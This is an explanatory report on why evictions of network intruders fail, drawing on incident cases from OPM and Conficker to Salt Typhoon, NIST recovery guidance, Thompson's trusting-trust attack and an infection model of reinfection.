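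The intruders used a genuine, digitally signed antivirus program to start the new backdoor, which then ran inside a standard Windows process, so both looked legitimate. The backdoor tried to contact its operators' server but got no response, and SecureWorks found no sign that anyone had used the backdoor. A search for similar behaviour found two more infected machines, and the organisation removed the intruders again. A search for the files and internet addresses from the first intrusion would have missed all of these infections, because the intruders had changed every file and address. SecureWorks sells the software that detected the backdoor, but its reasoning is consistent with Aldridge's advice to act immediately after an eviction.

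In *Detection déjà vu*, Lambert and Donohue describe a case where it is much less clear how the intruder got back in. Their employer, the security firm Red Canary, worked on the same network twice within a year. In the first intrusion, the intruder ran commands through PowerShell, a tool built into Windows, and stored scripts in the Windows settings database so that they would run again. Responders found these fairly easily and removed them. Months later, what appears to be the same intruder was using recently set up servers and had packed the PowerShell code into compiled files, which are harder to detect. Some of this code ran inside the Windows service that tidies up hard drives.

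Lambert and Donohue present this as the intruder escalating in response to being removed. That fits the evidence, but they don't explain how the intruder got back in. In both intrusions, they found the same remote-control program on a server that manages Windows accounts, but it was a different server the second time. The first cleanup may have missed the second server, or the intruder may have reached it later with an administrator's stolen password. A team that knew only about the change of tools would still have to investigate all four causes.

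Sometimes nobody looks for the cause of an attack. At-Bay's *The Breach That Never Closed* describes a commercial property company whose IT contractor restored its systems from backups after an attack and considered the matter closed. About two years later, a security alert brought in responders from At-Bay, an insurer that also sells monitoring. While preparing to restore the company's account directory, they found files encrypted during the earlier attack. They also learned that criminals had listed the company on a website for publishing stolen data, without the company knowing.

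At-Bay, an insurer, says that the original attacker still had access, and the insurer rebuilt every server and workstation on a separate network. Its account is promotional and doesn't identify the surviving foothold or show that the same attacker caused the new alert. However, the encrypted files show that the first recovery was incomplete and that nobody had checked it. The contractor had restored the company's service without trying to evict the attacker, so it would be unfair to call this a failed eviction.

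*Lurking danger* (2025), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a more encouraging case. An organisation detected unauthorised activity in 2025 and asked the NCSC for help. The NCSC and a commercial firm concluded that a sophisticated, persistent group was responsible. The firm worked out how far the group had got, the organisation reset credentials immediately, and the NCSC verified that the group had stolen no data. The NCSC credits the outcome largely to strong passwords, multi-factor login and a segmented network, all in place before the intrusion.

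Those defences would have helped in several of the other cases. X2 could not have entered OPM with only a contractor's password if the login had required a second proof of identity. But New Zealand's centre says the group's goal remains unknown, so it is hard to tell how close the intruders came to achieving it. The centre also does not say whether they tried again. The centre's case is good evidence that prompt work can limit an intrusion, but weaker evidence that the intruders stayed out.

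### How often intruders return

Few organisations have published a rate of repeat compromise. Mandiant first did so in 2013 and did so again in *M-Trends 2018* (2018). Security Intelligence's *Nearly Half of Organizations Targeted Again Within a Year* reports both figures. In the 2013 edition, 38% of clients had suffered another attack after a successful cleanup. In the 2018 edition, 49% of customers of Mandiant's monitoring service who had cleaned up after a significant attack suffered another within one year.

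These numbers don't show that the problem got worse. The 2018 figure covers only organisations that paid for monitoring, which would notice more of the attacks against them and may have bought the service because they expected trouble. It also counts attacks by "the same or a similarly motivated" group, so some victims were attacked by a different group. And an attack after a cleanup doesn't necessarily mean the cleanup failed. SecureWorks' client could count as a repeat victim, even though it caught its intruders before they did anything.

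Mandiant's 2026 edition uses "prior compromise" to mean access that one group has gained and then sold or handed to another. SecurityWeek reports that this was the way in for 10% of intrusions in 2025, and Mandiant puts it at 30% for ransomware. These figures are not a newer repeat rate, but they matter when planning a cleanup because a foothold the valve maker's team overlooks could let in criminals who had nothing to do with the original spies.

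Kaspersky's *Missed incidents, persistent threats, and response gaps* reports the security firm's 2025 results from searching clients' networks for intrusions the clients had missed. About 17% of requests for these searches came from organisations that had just dealt with an incident. Kaspersky rated 40.7% of the problems it found at these organisations as high in severity, compared with 27.7% at clients that had asked for a routine audit.

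Kaspersky infers that incident response often leaves other threats in place. In one supporting case, a midsize company's responders had dealt with the intrusion that set off the alert, but a wider search then found several more footholds on machines they hadn't investigated. One was a scheduled task on a web server that would download a web shell again whenever someone deleted it. Kaspersky doesn't establish that the same intruder was behind them all, and a data-stealing program it found on one workstation looks more like ordinary crime.

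The percentages are weaker support than the case. They are shares of the problems found, not of the organisations searched, so they don't measure how many cleanups had failed. An organisation that pays for a second search after an incident may also have good reason to suspect something is wrong. Low-severity findings made up about a third of the problems in each group, so the groups differed almost entirely in how the rest were split between medium and high severity.

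Of the web shells Kaspersky found, 40% were in backups. In a quarter of its projects, the client also had an incomplete list of its own machines. Kaspersky describes staff deleting a web shell from a cloud server missing from that list, and the backup system later restoring it. This would look as if the intruder had returned.

### Why published cases mislead

Almost every detailed public account of an eviction involves a failure, a famous victim or a company with something to sell. Organisations have little reason to announce that they removed a spy who never came back. The OPM case is public in detail because the theft led to a congressional investigation, and the DNC case because the intrusion led to a prosecution.

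An organisation that doesn't notice an intruder's return will record the eviction as a success, as OPM did from May 2014 until April 2015. Mandiant reports that in only 52% of its 2025 investigations did organisations find the first evidence of the intrusion themselves; in the rest, someone else had to tell them. There is no reason to think that victims are much better at noticing a second intrusion by people who have learned from the first.

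These two effects distort the evidence in opposite directions. In an invented example, intruders get back in within a year after 30 of 100 evictions. The victims notice 20 of these returns and record the other 80 evictions as successes. Four of the noticed failures and one of the apparent successes become public. Someone who reads only the published cases will see a failure rate of 80%, while someone with all the victims' records will calculate 20%. The true rate is 30%, but neither reader can work it out without knowing how many returns the victims missed.

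The diagnoses in the published cases are also uncertain, because intruders delete logs, restarts wipe memory, and old records expire. Even after a year's work, the House committee could not fully establish how and when the intruders had entered OPM's network. When evidence is lost, a missed foothold can look like a new attack, particularly if the only surviving evidence is a recent malicious email. Responders who did the first cleanup also have a reason to prefer the new-attack explanation, since it means they didn't miss anything.

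The cases are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. To estimate a useful rate, researchers would have to choose a group of evictions before anyone knew the outcomes, then have a different team search each network again after, say, a year and record the cause of any return. That team could still miss an intruder, but it would at least check the organisations that believe their evictions succeeded.

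## Recovery as restored service and as restored trust

"Recovery" can mean that a service works again, or that there is good reason to believe the adversary no longer controls it. An organisation that doesn't notice an intruder's return usually has working systems, which is partly why it thinks it has recovered. The valve maker can test whether a service works by opening a drawing or taking an order, but it has to rely on what investigators found and how the team rebuilt to infer whether the intruders have gone.

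NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, SP 800-184 (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), uses both meanings of recovery. Its definition, taken from a federal security plan, concerns the timely restoration of capabilities and services that an attack has impaired. In its hypothetical data breach, however, the team keeps monitoring after the services return because it wants "exclusive control of the operational environment". An unused backdoor would deny the organisation that control without impairing any service.

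A service can be available without being trustworthy, either by accident or by choice. Bartock and colleagues describe staff who restore a directory of accounts while the adversary still holds an account that can manage it, so the adversary can log in again along with everyone else. *Recovery and Aftermath*, a book chapter by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues at Google, describes a company whose most important database is compromised and will take weeks to rebuild. The company knows not to trust the database, but keeps it running on a separate network with tight limits on its traffic.

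During an eviction, systems are often trusted before they are back in service. A new file server may be as clean as the team can make it, but the engineers can't use it until someone connects it.

Bartock and colleagues write that recovery is usually a matter of degree, with different systems at different stages. A few days after its eviction, the valve maker might look like this:

| System | Does it work? | Is there good reason to trust it? |
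|---|---|---|
| New directory server | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuilt file server | No, staff are still checking the drawings | Yes |
| Ordering system | Yes, on a restricted network | No |
| Test-bench computer | Yes | No, but nobody has realised |

Managers tend to hear about the middle column. Bartock and colleagues suggest judging the quality of a recovery by measures such as uptime, the number of business disruptions, the satisfaction of business managers and the share of backup restorations that succeed. The backdoor on the test bench would not worsen any of these measures. But the guide warns that in an unfamiliar incident, misused measurements can produce "a false sense of recovery".

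### When to start and when to stop

Before recovery begins in earnest, Bartock and colleagues want investigators to reach two findings:

- what the adversary is after, at least in outline, or an expert's confirmation that its objective is not apparent
- with high confidence, how the adversary keeps its access, or that it does not intend to keep it

If the valve maker's team knows that the intruder wants drawings, it knows to examine every machine that holds them. The requirement to identify the objective is easy to meet, however, because an expert can instead confirm that the objective can't be determined. The requirement about access is much harder to meet. Bartock and colleagues say that most targeted attacks in large campaigns use several well-hidden persistence mechanisms, so a team that has found one backdoor should expect more. They don't define "high" confidence.

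Starting to remove an intruder too soon may alert the adversary, who then changes tactics, and the investigators lose the signs they were following. Perry and colleagues give an example in which a team rebuilds six compromised machines without knowing how the attack began. The attacker, who still controls a seventh machine, sees the six go offline and may destroy everything still within reach. Ransomware and threats to destroy systems are exceptions, because a deadline may force the organisation to start with incomplete findings.

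This is Aldridge's case for waiting, applied to rebuilding. Perry and colleagues also share his main exception, for an attacker who is already stealing sensitive data or destroying systems. The team in NIST's data-breach example accepts that it may have missed something, so it strengthens its monitoring and isolation before it starts, in case the attacker reacts.

Bartock and colleagues also let an organisation declare recovery over before it is complete. A company may have hundreds of switched-off virtual machines in storage, and finding the ones the intruder altered could take months. If the company sets up automatic checks to identify affected machines and alert staff, it can end the recovery and treat any it finds later as a new incident. This is sensible for switched-off machines, which can do nothing until someone starts them, but riskier for running ones. In both cases, the checks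 must be able to detect what the intruder left.

In Revision 3 of the incident-response guide, Nelson and colleagues set out recovery as a series of shorter steps.

| Step | Bartock and colleagues (2016) | Nelson and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Reach the two findings, and consider whether starting will alert the adversary | Begin during or after the response, and brief everyone who has a part in recovery |
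| Backups | Use the investigators' timeline to choose the last known good state | Check for signs of compromise, corruption and other faults before use |
| Restored systems | Confirm that the original weaknesses are gone, then have business staff test them | Check for signs of compromise and fix the root causes before putting them into use |
| Ending | Stop when set milestones are met, possibly with monitoring in place of a complete cleanup | Stop when the organisation's criteria are met, and write a report |

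The Barracuda and BRICKSTORM cases exposed the weaknesses of both approaches to backups. A check can miss unfamiliar malware, and a team can choose by date only if it knows when the intruder arrived. Perry and colleagues suggest searching old monitoring data for a point at which a system's behaviour changed. The team would then need to skip every backup made after that point, and possibly some earlier ones, because an intruder can be present for months without changing anything the company measures.

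The guide by Nelson and colleagues leaves the criteria for ending recovery to each organisation. A company in a hurry could choose criteria that cover only restored service, and so follow the guide while intruders were still in its systems. It would be safer to have two people sign off separately, one on whether the systems work and the other on the evidence that the intruders have gone.

### The order of a rebuild

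The valve maker needs a clean place to work before it restores its most valuable system, because an infected machine could compromise that system again as soon as the two connect. Perry and colleagues describe an attacker who controls several laptops and the configuration server, which installs settings on every laptop. The team first creates an isolated network, installs a fresh operating system on a replacement configuration server and enters its settings by hand. It then builds new laptops from that server. If it rebuilt the laptops first, the old server could put the attacker's changes back.

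The team also has to keep its plan private, as it did before the eviction. Perry and colleagues recommend running a new messaging system on new, inexpensive computers.

Identity systems come next because file servers and email usually need a directory before anyone can log in to them, and because whoever can manage the directory can undo the rest of the work. Bartock and colleagues note that an adversary might keep that power through a forgotten administrator's account, a service account with too many privileges, a management tool with software on every machine, or a component of the system that issues certificates. The valve maker should therefore not copy its old administrators' accounts into the new directory without asking who needs each one.

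Then the team restores data, starting with the data that controls the infrastructure, such as firewall rules and lists of permissions, and then business data. A recent backup of the drawings contains the engineers' latest work but may also contain the intruders' changes, while an older one may contain neither. Perry and colleagues note that combining the two can require custom tools, which a company should build and test before it needs them. The valve maker could take programs only from the vendors' installers and drawings from the recent backup, then have engineers compare critical dimensions with printed copies. This comparison mainly guards against sabotage, since spies have little reason to alter a valve's design.

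Services are restored last, in an order that follows a map of their dependencies. Some dependencies don't appear on any network diagram. Bartock and colleagues give the example of a person who mails a result from one system to a colleague, who types it into another.

This order can conflict with business priorities. The sales director will want the ordering system on the first day, when there is no directory for it to use. The guide recommends planning to work at reduced capacity. For example, the valve maker might take orders by telephone for a week.

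For a while the new network has to exchange data with systems that nobody has cleaned. Suppose the ordering system can't be rebuilt until next month. The team could let a machine on the new network collect a plain list of orders from it every hour, but block any connection the ordering system tries to open and raise an alarm. Administrators should not use their new passwords on the ordering system, in case it has a keylogger.

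Such arrangements tend to outlast their purpose. Perry and colleagues ask what happens if moving the data takes six months instead of two weeks, and someone who has forgotten about the compromise or never heard of it reconnects the machine. They suggest putting conspicuous stickers on quarantined equipment and watching the network for that equipment's hardware addresses.

### Maersk after NotPetya

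The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild almost everything at once. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya reached the company through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, then copied itself from machine to machine and scrambled their drives. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the files.

Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* the following year that Maersk had backups of most of its servers but none of its domain controllers, the machines that run Active Directory. It had about 150 of them, each copying its data to the others, and had assumed they would not all fail together. NotPetya destroyed all but one, in an office in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to England by air. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic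 Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

The case shows why organisations restore identity systems early in a recovery. Maersk could restore individual servers, but it needed the directory to connect them to each other and to its staff. The case also shows that one offline copy of the directory is better protection than 150 synchronised copies.

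Maersk's recovery is a less useful guide to evicting a spy. NotPetya spread automatically, and public accounts of the rebuild mention no intruder working against it. Maersk could trust the Ghanaian controller largely because the machine had been off when the malware spread. If the valve maker's intruders had spent months in Active Directory, a surviving controller would still contain any accounts they had created and the key they had stolen to forge tickets. Restoring from it would bring back the valve maker's service as quickly as Maersk's, but it would also restore the intruders' access.

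### The tools that do the rebuilding

Every rebuild begins with a trusted baseline, which is the set of things the defender assumes are clean, such as an installer, a backup program or a new laptop. An intruder who has altered part of that baseline may get into whatever the defender builds with it.

Often the team can trace the problem back to the tools used to restore data or build software. If an attacker has put malicious code into a backup tool, Perry and colleagues say, staff must repair the tool before they restore any data. If the attacker has altered a software library on the machines that build the company's programs, staff must find every program built while it was there and everywhere those programs went. But the tools for this search could also be compromised.

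The best-known form of this problem comes from Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave on receiving the Turing Award. People write programs as readable source code, and a compiler translates the source into instructions for the machine. The C compiler is itself written in C, so making a new version requires an existing one. Thompson used this in three steps:

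1. He changed the compiler's source so that whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added another change, which took effect when the compiler translated a compiler. It inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

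After that, the source code of the login program and of the compiler was clean, but every compiler built with the old one contained both changes. A defender could read every line, find nothing wrong, rebuild everything and still have the backdoor. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have chosen another tool that handles programs, or even a processor's microcode, where such a change would be harder to find.

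Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, the supplier built the suspect compiler from its own source code, using an earlier copy made from the same source. The tester then compiles that source twice:

stage 1 = the source, compiled by the unrelated compiler

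stage 2 = the source, compiled by stage 1

Stage 1 will not match the suspect compiler byte for byte, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same instructions. But it should behave as the source specifies. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it behaves that way too, so both should produce identical output from identical input, and Stage 2 should match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect contains Thompson's hidden changes, Stage 2 won't match it, because the unrelated compiler presumably did not insert them.

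Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers. One was GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use, and another was a small compiler with a deliberately planted attack. The main assumptions are:

- The tester has the source code and can repeat the build exactly, with the same input always giving the same output.
- The unrelated compiler interprets the source in the same way as the original.
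- The unrelated compiler, the machines and the program that compares the results contain nothing that would affect this test.

The unrelated compiler can be slow, faulty or even malicious, as long as its faults don't affect the result. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source for malicious code. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption was false. The cause could be an attack or something harmless, such as a date stored in the file.

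In a discussion on the news site LWN, *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (2013), a reader objected that the word "fully" in Wheeler's title went too far, because the test needs a compiler the tester already trusts and Thompson's point therefore stands. Evron (2009) had argued more broadly to Wheeler on a mailing list that the chain of trust extends beyond compilers and that people eventually have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that testers can define "compiler" broadly enough to include other components, and in the dissertation he extends the test to operating systems and microcode.

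Wheeler's test changes what the defender has to take on faith, although the critics are right that the regress never quite ends. A defender who doesn't run the test relies on one supplier. To defeat it, an attacker must have planted changes with the same effect in both compilers, without knowing which one the defender will choose. The defender can repeat the test with a third compiler, or write a private one. Wheeler compares a successful test to a legal proof, which is a fairer description than the "fully" in his title.

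Hardware is harder to test this way. Wheeler points out that the tester would need a reliable way to tell whether two chips are the same, as well as layout details that manufacturers often withhold even from the chip's designers. A successful test would also apply only to the chip examined, since the next one off the production line might differ.

The valve maker can't run Wheeler's test on Windows because it doesn't have the source code. It can still check a tool by an independent route, for example by downloading the installer on a computer that has never connected to the company's network and comparing the file with the copy its staff use. This fails if the vendor's own copy has been compromised, as Orion's was. The company should check its backup program and configuration server before its compilers, since the intruders could have altered the first two with the access they already had.

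### What no rebuild can return

Even a perfect rebuild cannot recover the data that intruders have already copied. In 2012, NIST advised against spending limited resources on a long response to incidents it classed as "not recoverable", unless the work would help prevent similar ones. It suggested handing part of the job to senior staff, who could plan how to prevent future breaches and warn the people whose data the intruders had taken.

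Bartock and colleagues are less clear about this. In their data-breach example, attackers steal customers' personal information, and the organisation pays for credit monitoring. When the servers and databases are back in a known good state, the team confirms that restoration "has fully occurred". That is true of the systems, but the attackers still have the customers' information.

How much this matters depends on whether the victim can make the stolen data useless. The valve maker can replace a password or an encryption key, and a bank can issue a new card number, but the people whose fingerprints X2 stole from OPM can't change them. The drawings are in between, because they lose value as the company brings out new designs. The intruders also know how the old network was laid out, which administrators had access to what, and whom the engineers trust by email. The company can change the layout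 and the access when it rebuilds, but its engineers will probably keep trusting the same suppliers.

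## Reinfection from machines the defender does not control

Even if the valve maker cleans every machine it owns and invalidates every stolen password, the intruders still control the small supplier's mailbox and can use it to send an engineer another price list.

Re-entry means that people use an outside machine like this to break in again, while reinfection means that self-copying code comes back from one by itself. Reinfection is easier to study because copies of a worm behave much alike and researchers can count them.

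### Suppliers, other victims and abandoned machines

The supplier is the easiest of these outsiders to deal with. The valve maker can call it, explain what happened and refuse its attachments until it has cleaned up its machines. But the valve maker can't check the cleanup, and a supplier with ten employees may have nobody able to do it.

Another victim can be dangerous because of the information it stores. In 2024 a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon broke into the Army National Guard network of one US state. According to a Department of Homeland Security memo quoted in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), the group collected administrators' credentials and network diagrams for the Guard's networks in every other state. Even if those other networks had no intruder, they needed new passwords, and their staff could know that only if somebody told them.

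Defenders often have no one to contact about an abandoned machine. Volt Typhoon, a different Chinese group, hid the origin of its attacks behind the KV Botnet, a network of compromised home and small-office routers. Most were so old that their makers no longer issued updates. The FBI removed the malware from them in early 2024 under a court order, but the Justice Department warned that restarting a router would undo the FBI's protection and leave it open to reinfection.

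*Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon then relied more heavily on a method that researchers at the telecom company Lumen call Silent Train. The group links several compromised routers and other devices into a chain, works through it for about four hours on average, and then dismantles it. It can build a new chain from different devices in under two minutes. A company that blocks the last device in a chain is therefore probably blocking a stranger's router that the intruders no longer use. Michael Horka, who led the research, told Kapko that there is no single network to take down.

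### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm on the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989, *With Microscope and Tweezers*). It reached thousands of them and disrupted normal work for many days (Spafford, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*). The worm spread by exploiting flaws in common Unix programs, guessing passwords, and logging in to machines that did not ask their neighbours for a password.

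Removing the worm from one machine was simple because it deleted its own files and ran only in memory. An administrator could stop its processes or restart the computer. At the University of Utah, an administrator killed every copy on one machine at 10:20 p.m. By 10:41 the worm was back and the machine was overloaded again. The administrator restarted the machine, but by 11:21 it was even busier than before.

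The cleaning had removed every copy of the worm, but the machines were reinfected because neighbouring machines still carried it and the flaws that had let it in were still open. Cohen had predicted this endless cycle of cleaning and reinfection four years earlier, but here the copies came from other institutions' computers as well as the university's own.

Many sites disconnected from the network, which stopped the reinfection but also cut them off from the email in which programmers elsewhere were distributing fixes. An administrator who disconnected a machine, cleaned it and reconnected it without a fix left it as vulnerable as before.

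### Agent.btz

The US military's classified networks had no connection to the Internet, but in 2008 a worm called Agent.btz reached them. It copied itself to any USB drive plugged into an infected computer, and from the drive to the next computer. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the intrusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He traced it to a drive inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Some of those involved in the cleanup told *Wired* that they doubted a foreign agency was responsible, partly because the worm was a variant of a fairly ordinary one.

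The cleanup took about 14 months, according to press accounts, and USB drives help explain why. A search of the network won't find an infected drive in a desk drawer. The drive may belong to a contractor, or to someone who has since moved to another base. Months after a team has cleaned every computer in a building, someone can plug in the drive and bring the worm back.

The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008 and began to relax the ban in 2010. The ban cut off the worm's route between machines, so a cleaned computer was more likely to stay clean, but it did not remove the worm from computers already infected. It also inconvenienced staff who used drives to move files between separate networks.

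### Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it exploited. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm, reports that infection attempts recorded by sensors at the research institute SRI rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 an hour in 15 hours. The earlier rate was little more than the usual background.

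Each machine infected with Conficker calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could send orders to all the machines by registering one name on the list. Researchers worked out the calculation, so they could register the names first. A security firm had tried this against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, but lost control after about two weeks because it couldn't afford to keep registering names. This time ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees. When Microsoft and its partners announced the working group on 12 February 2009, they held every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

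The malware's author was watching the group's work and released a new version, which was identified within weeks. It generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, most of them run by individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade those countries' registries to help, and most did. The new version also let infected machines update each other directly, without contacting any domain. In March the group missed two domains by mistake, and in all nearly a million machines received the upgrade.

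The group contained Conficker but did not eradicate it. The group's members considered keeping the botnet out of its author's control their greatest success and failing to clean the infected machines their greatest failure. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the first two versions. The number had levelled off, but cleaning was not visibly reducing it.

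The Rendon Group gives several reasons why cleaning failed. Microsoft had published a patch and a removal tool, but neither reached people who didn't update their computers. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker used so little of a machine's capacity that many owners had no reason to suspect it. Later versions blocked the websites of antivirus companies and deleted the restore points that let owners return Windows to an earlier state.

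Reinfection undid some of the cleaning that people did attempt. From its second version, Conficker could spread on USB drives. Owners who backed up their files to a USB drive before cleaning the computer reinfected it when they reconnected the drive. One employee's drive could reinfect a company's whole network. Conficker's last version also altered the Windows service that the worm had used to enter, so that the worm could enter again.

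The worm kept spreading without its author. Dark Reading (2012) reports that Microsoft found it on 1.7 million machines at the end of 2011, and that by then it was spreading mainly through weak or stolen passwords, which the patch did not prevent. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the group took over the worm's domains.

The damage that containment prevented is harder to estimate. Conficker did little with the machines it infected, apart from a few weeks in 2009 when it installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. The Rendon Group notes that Conficker's author did not seem to be trying as hard as possible and may have been put off by the attention. But the defenders could not have known that in advance, and a botnet of several million machines was a serious threat whoever controlled it.

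### The standard infection model

Epidemiologists have a simple model for diseases that people can catch repeatedly, and it also suits machines that defenders clean without making them immune. With an extra term for infection from outside, it is:

di/dt = (b·i + e)(1 − i) − d·i

- i is the share of the organisation's machines that are infected, and di/dt is how fast that share changes.
- b is the spread rate, the number of machines that one infected machine would infect each day if all the others were clean.
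- d is the cleaning rate, the daily rate at which defenders clean infected machines. An infection lasts 1/d days on average.
- e is the outside pressure, the daily rate at which machines beyond the organisation's control infect each clean machine.

The first part of the equation adds new infections. Only clean machines, a share of 1 − i, can catch the worm. Each faces a risk of b·i from infected machines inside the network and e from outside. The second part subtracts the machines that defenders clean.

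Without outside pressure, e is zero and the equation becomes di/dt = i(b − d − b·i). If d is greater than b, the bracket is always negative, so the infection shrinks until it dies out. If d is less than b, the infected share settles at 1 − d/b.

With outside pressure, the infection cannot die out. When i is zero, the equation gives di/dt = e, so a clean network immediately starts to become infected again. If d is well above b, the infected share stays small, and the terms that multiply two small numbers hardly matter. Dropping them and setting di/dt to zero gives e = (d − b)i, so the share settles near e/(d − b).

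The table uses invented daily rates of b = 0.1 and e = 0.002.

| Cleaning rate (d) | Average length of an infection | Infected share without outside pressure | Infected share with outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 5 days | 0% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 days | 0% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 20 days | 50% | 52% |

Suppose the valve maker has 2,000 computers and cleans them at the fastest of these rates. About ten are infected at any time. Each day the company cleans five machines and gets five new infections, four of them from outside. If it cleaned every machine at midnight, the first new infection would arrive after about six hours on average, and the chance of a full day without one would be about 2%.

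If the company cleans slowly, at d = 0.05, the worm sustains itself inside the company, and outside pressure adds only two percentage points to the infected share. Halving that pressure would lower the share from 52% to 51%, whereas at d = 0.5 it would halve the share. A company that cleans slowly should therefore speed up its cleaning before it works on its suppliers and USB drives. Patching helps in both cases, because a machine without the flaw resists infection from inside and outside the company.

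The model also explains the Conficker group's mixed result. Registering domains kept the author's orders from reaching infected machines, but it didn't make those machines less infectious or get them cleaned faster, so there was no reason to expect the number of infections to fall.

### What the model leaves out

The equation assumes that any machine can infect any other and that all of them matter equally, but neither is true of the valve maker. If machines in the laboratory can't connect to those in the sales office, a worm spreads more slowly than the equation predicts. An infection level of 0.5%, or ten machines, is tolerable for a worm that sends spam but a disaster if one of the ten is the Active Directory server. A spy who wants drawings may need only one machine, which is 0.05% of the network.

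The model's most serious omission is an adversary who learns. The model treats b, d and e as fixed, but Conficker's author changed all three. Infecting USB drives raised the spread rate and the outside pressure, and blocking antivirus websites lowered the cleaning rate. Each version took the author weeks, which gave defenders time to analyse it, but an AI-driven worm might change faster.

A small change by the adversary can have a large effect if it pushes the cleaning rate below the spread rate. Suppose the valve maker is at the low-infection end of the table when the adversary learns to hide the worm from the company's scanner, so that an infection lasts 20 days instead of two. The infected share climbs from 0.5% to 25% in about six and a half weeks, and eventually to 52%, even though the defenders are working as well as before. They might notice the rise in time to buy a better scanner,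 but the adversary can respond to that too.

A patient intruder can lead defenders to underestimate the risk of reinfection from outside. Worms attack at a fairly steady rate, so a company can estimate the risk from them by counting attempts. But an intruder who controls a supplier's mailbox may not use it for a year, and during that time the same method would put the risk from that mailbox at zero.

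### Salt Typhoon and the telecom carriers

Telecom carriers are unusually exposed to each other because they have to exchange traffic. According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine large US carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. A report for CISA had warned in 2022 that outsiders could readily compromise US networks from anywhere in the world. One weakness it identified was SS7, an old system that phone companies use to pass calls and messages to one another. A former official told Gallagher that the group used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but two said it did not get in that way.

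In early December 2024, US officials said they could not predict when the carriers would fully evict Salt Typhoon. Later that month, AT&T said, "We detect no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time," according to Cybersecurity Dive. Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) took this to mean the intruders had gone. In January, Verizon (2025) said it had contained the incident, that an outside security firm had confirmed this, and that it had not detected the intruders "for some time".

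The companies claimed less than the headlines did. AT&T reported only what it could detect, and Verizon said it had contained the intrusion, not eradicated it. Both statements could be accurate even if a backdoor remained in a router. In a 2025 joint advisory, US and allied agencies warned that such groups alter carriers' routers to keep long-term access, and Cisco found that Salt Typhoon had kept its access in one case for more than three years.

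Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, called the group "largely contained" and "dormant" in the carriers' networks that year, according to The Verge Today's *Salt Typhoon telecom hackers are "not actively infiltrating information"*. That is closer to containment than to eviction, because a dormant intruder is still in the network.

The best evidence about AT&T and Verizon is probably in the assessments Mandiant carried out for them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked both companies for the assessments and then asked Mandiant. Cantwell (2026) writes that the companies refused and apparently stopped Mandiant from complying by claiming attorney-client privilege. She concludes that they are unwilling or unable to show that their networks are secure. A carrier has good reason not to publish a list of its weaknesses, but less reason to withhold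 it from a committee that can receive documents in confidence. Without the assessments, outsiders can't judge the companies' claims, though the refusal doesn't show that the claims are false.

T-Mobile's security chief, Jeff Simon, wrote in November 2024 that the intruders had come from the network of another carrier connected to T-Mobile's own. T-Mobile believed that network had been compromised and might still be. It could not clean the other carrier's machines, so it cut the connection. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds that Simon and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and physically cut the cable of a compromised system. They had been searching for suspicious activity for months, and early detection largely spared the company a widespread breach.

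No carrier can cut every such connection and stay in business, and some connections are hard to trace. In August 2026, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That alone doesn't show that the carrier helped the group, since traffic crosses many networks whose owners don't know its purpose.

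In February 2026, Michael Machtinger of the FBI said that the threat from the group and the rest of China's intelligence apparatus was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). He also said that companies that worked with the government early had been the most successful at limiting the damage. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed whether the group was fully out of American networks.

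The companies and the FBI may be talking about different things. A carrier can speak only for its own network, while the FBI is concerned with a group that has affected more than 80 countries and can try to break into any carrier again from any of them. Both accounts could be right if AT&T and Verizon are clean today but some neighbouring networks are compromised.

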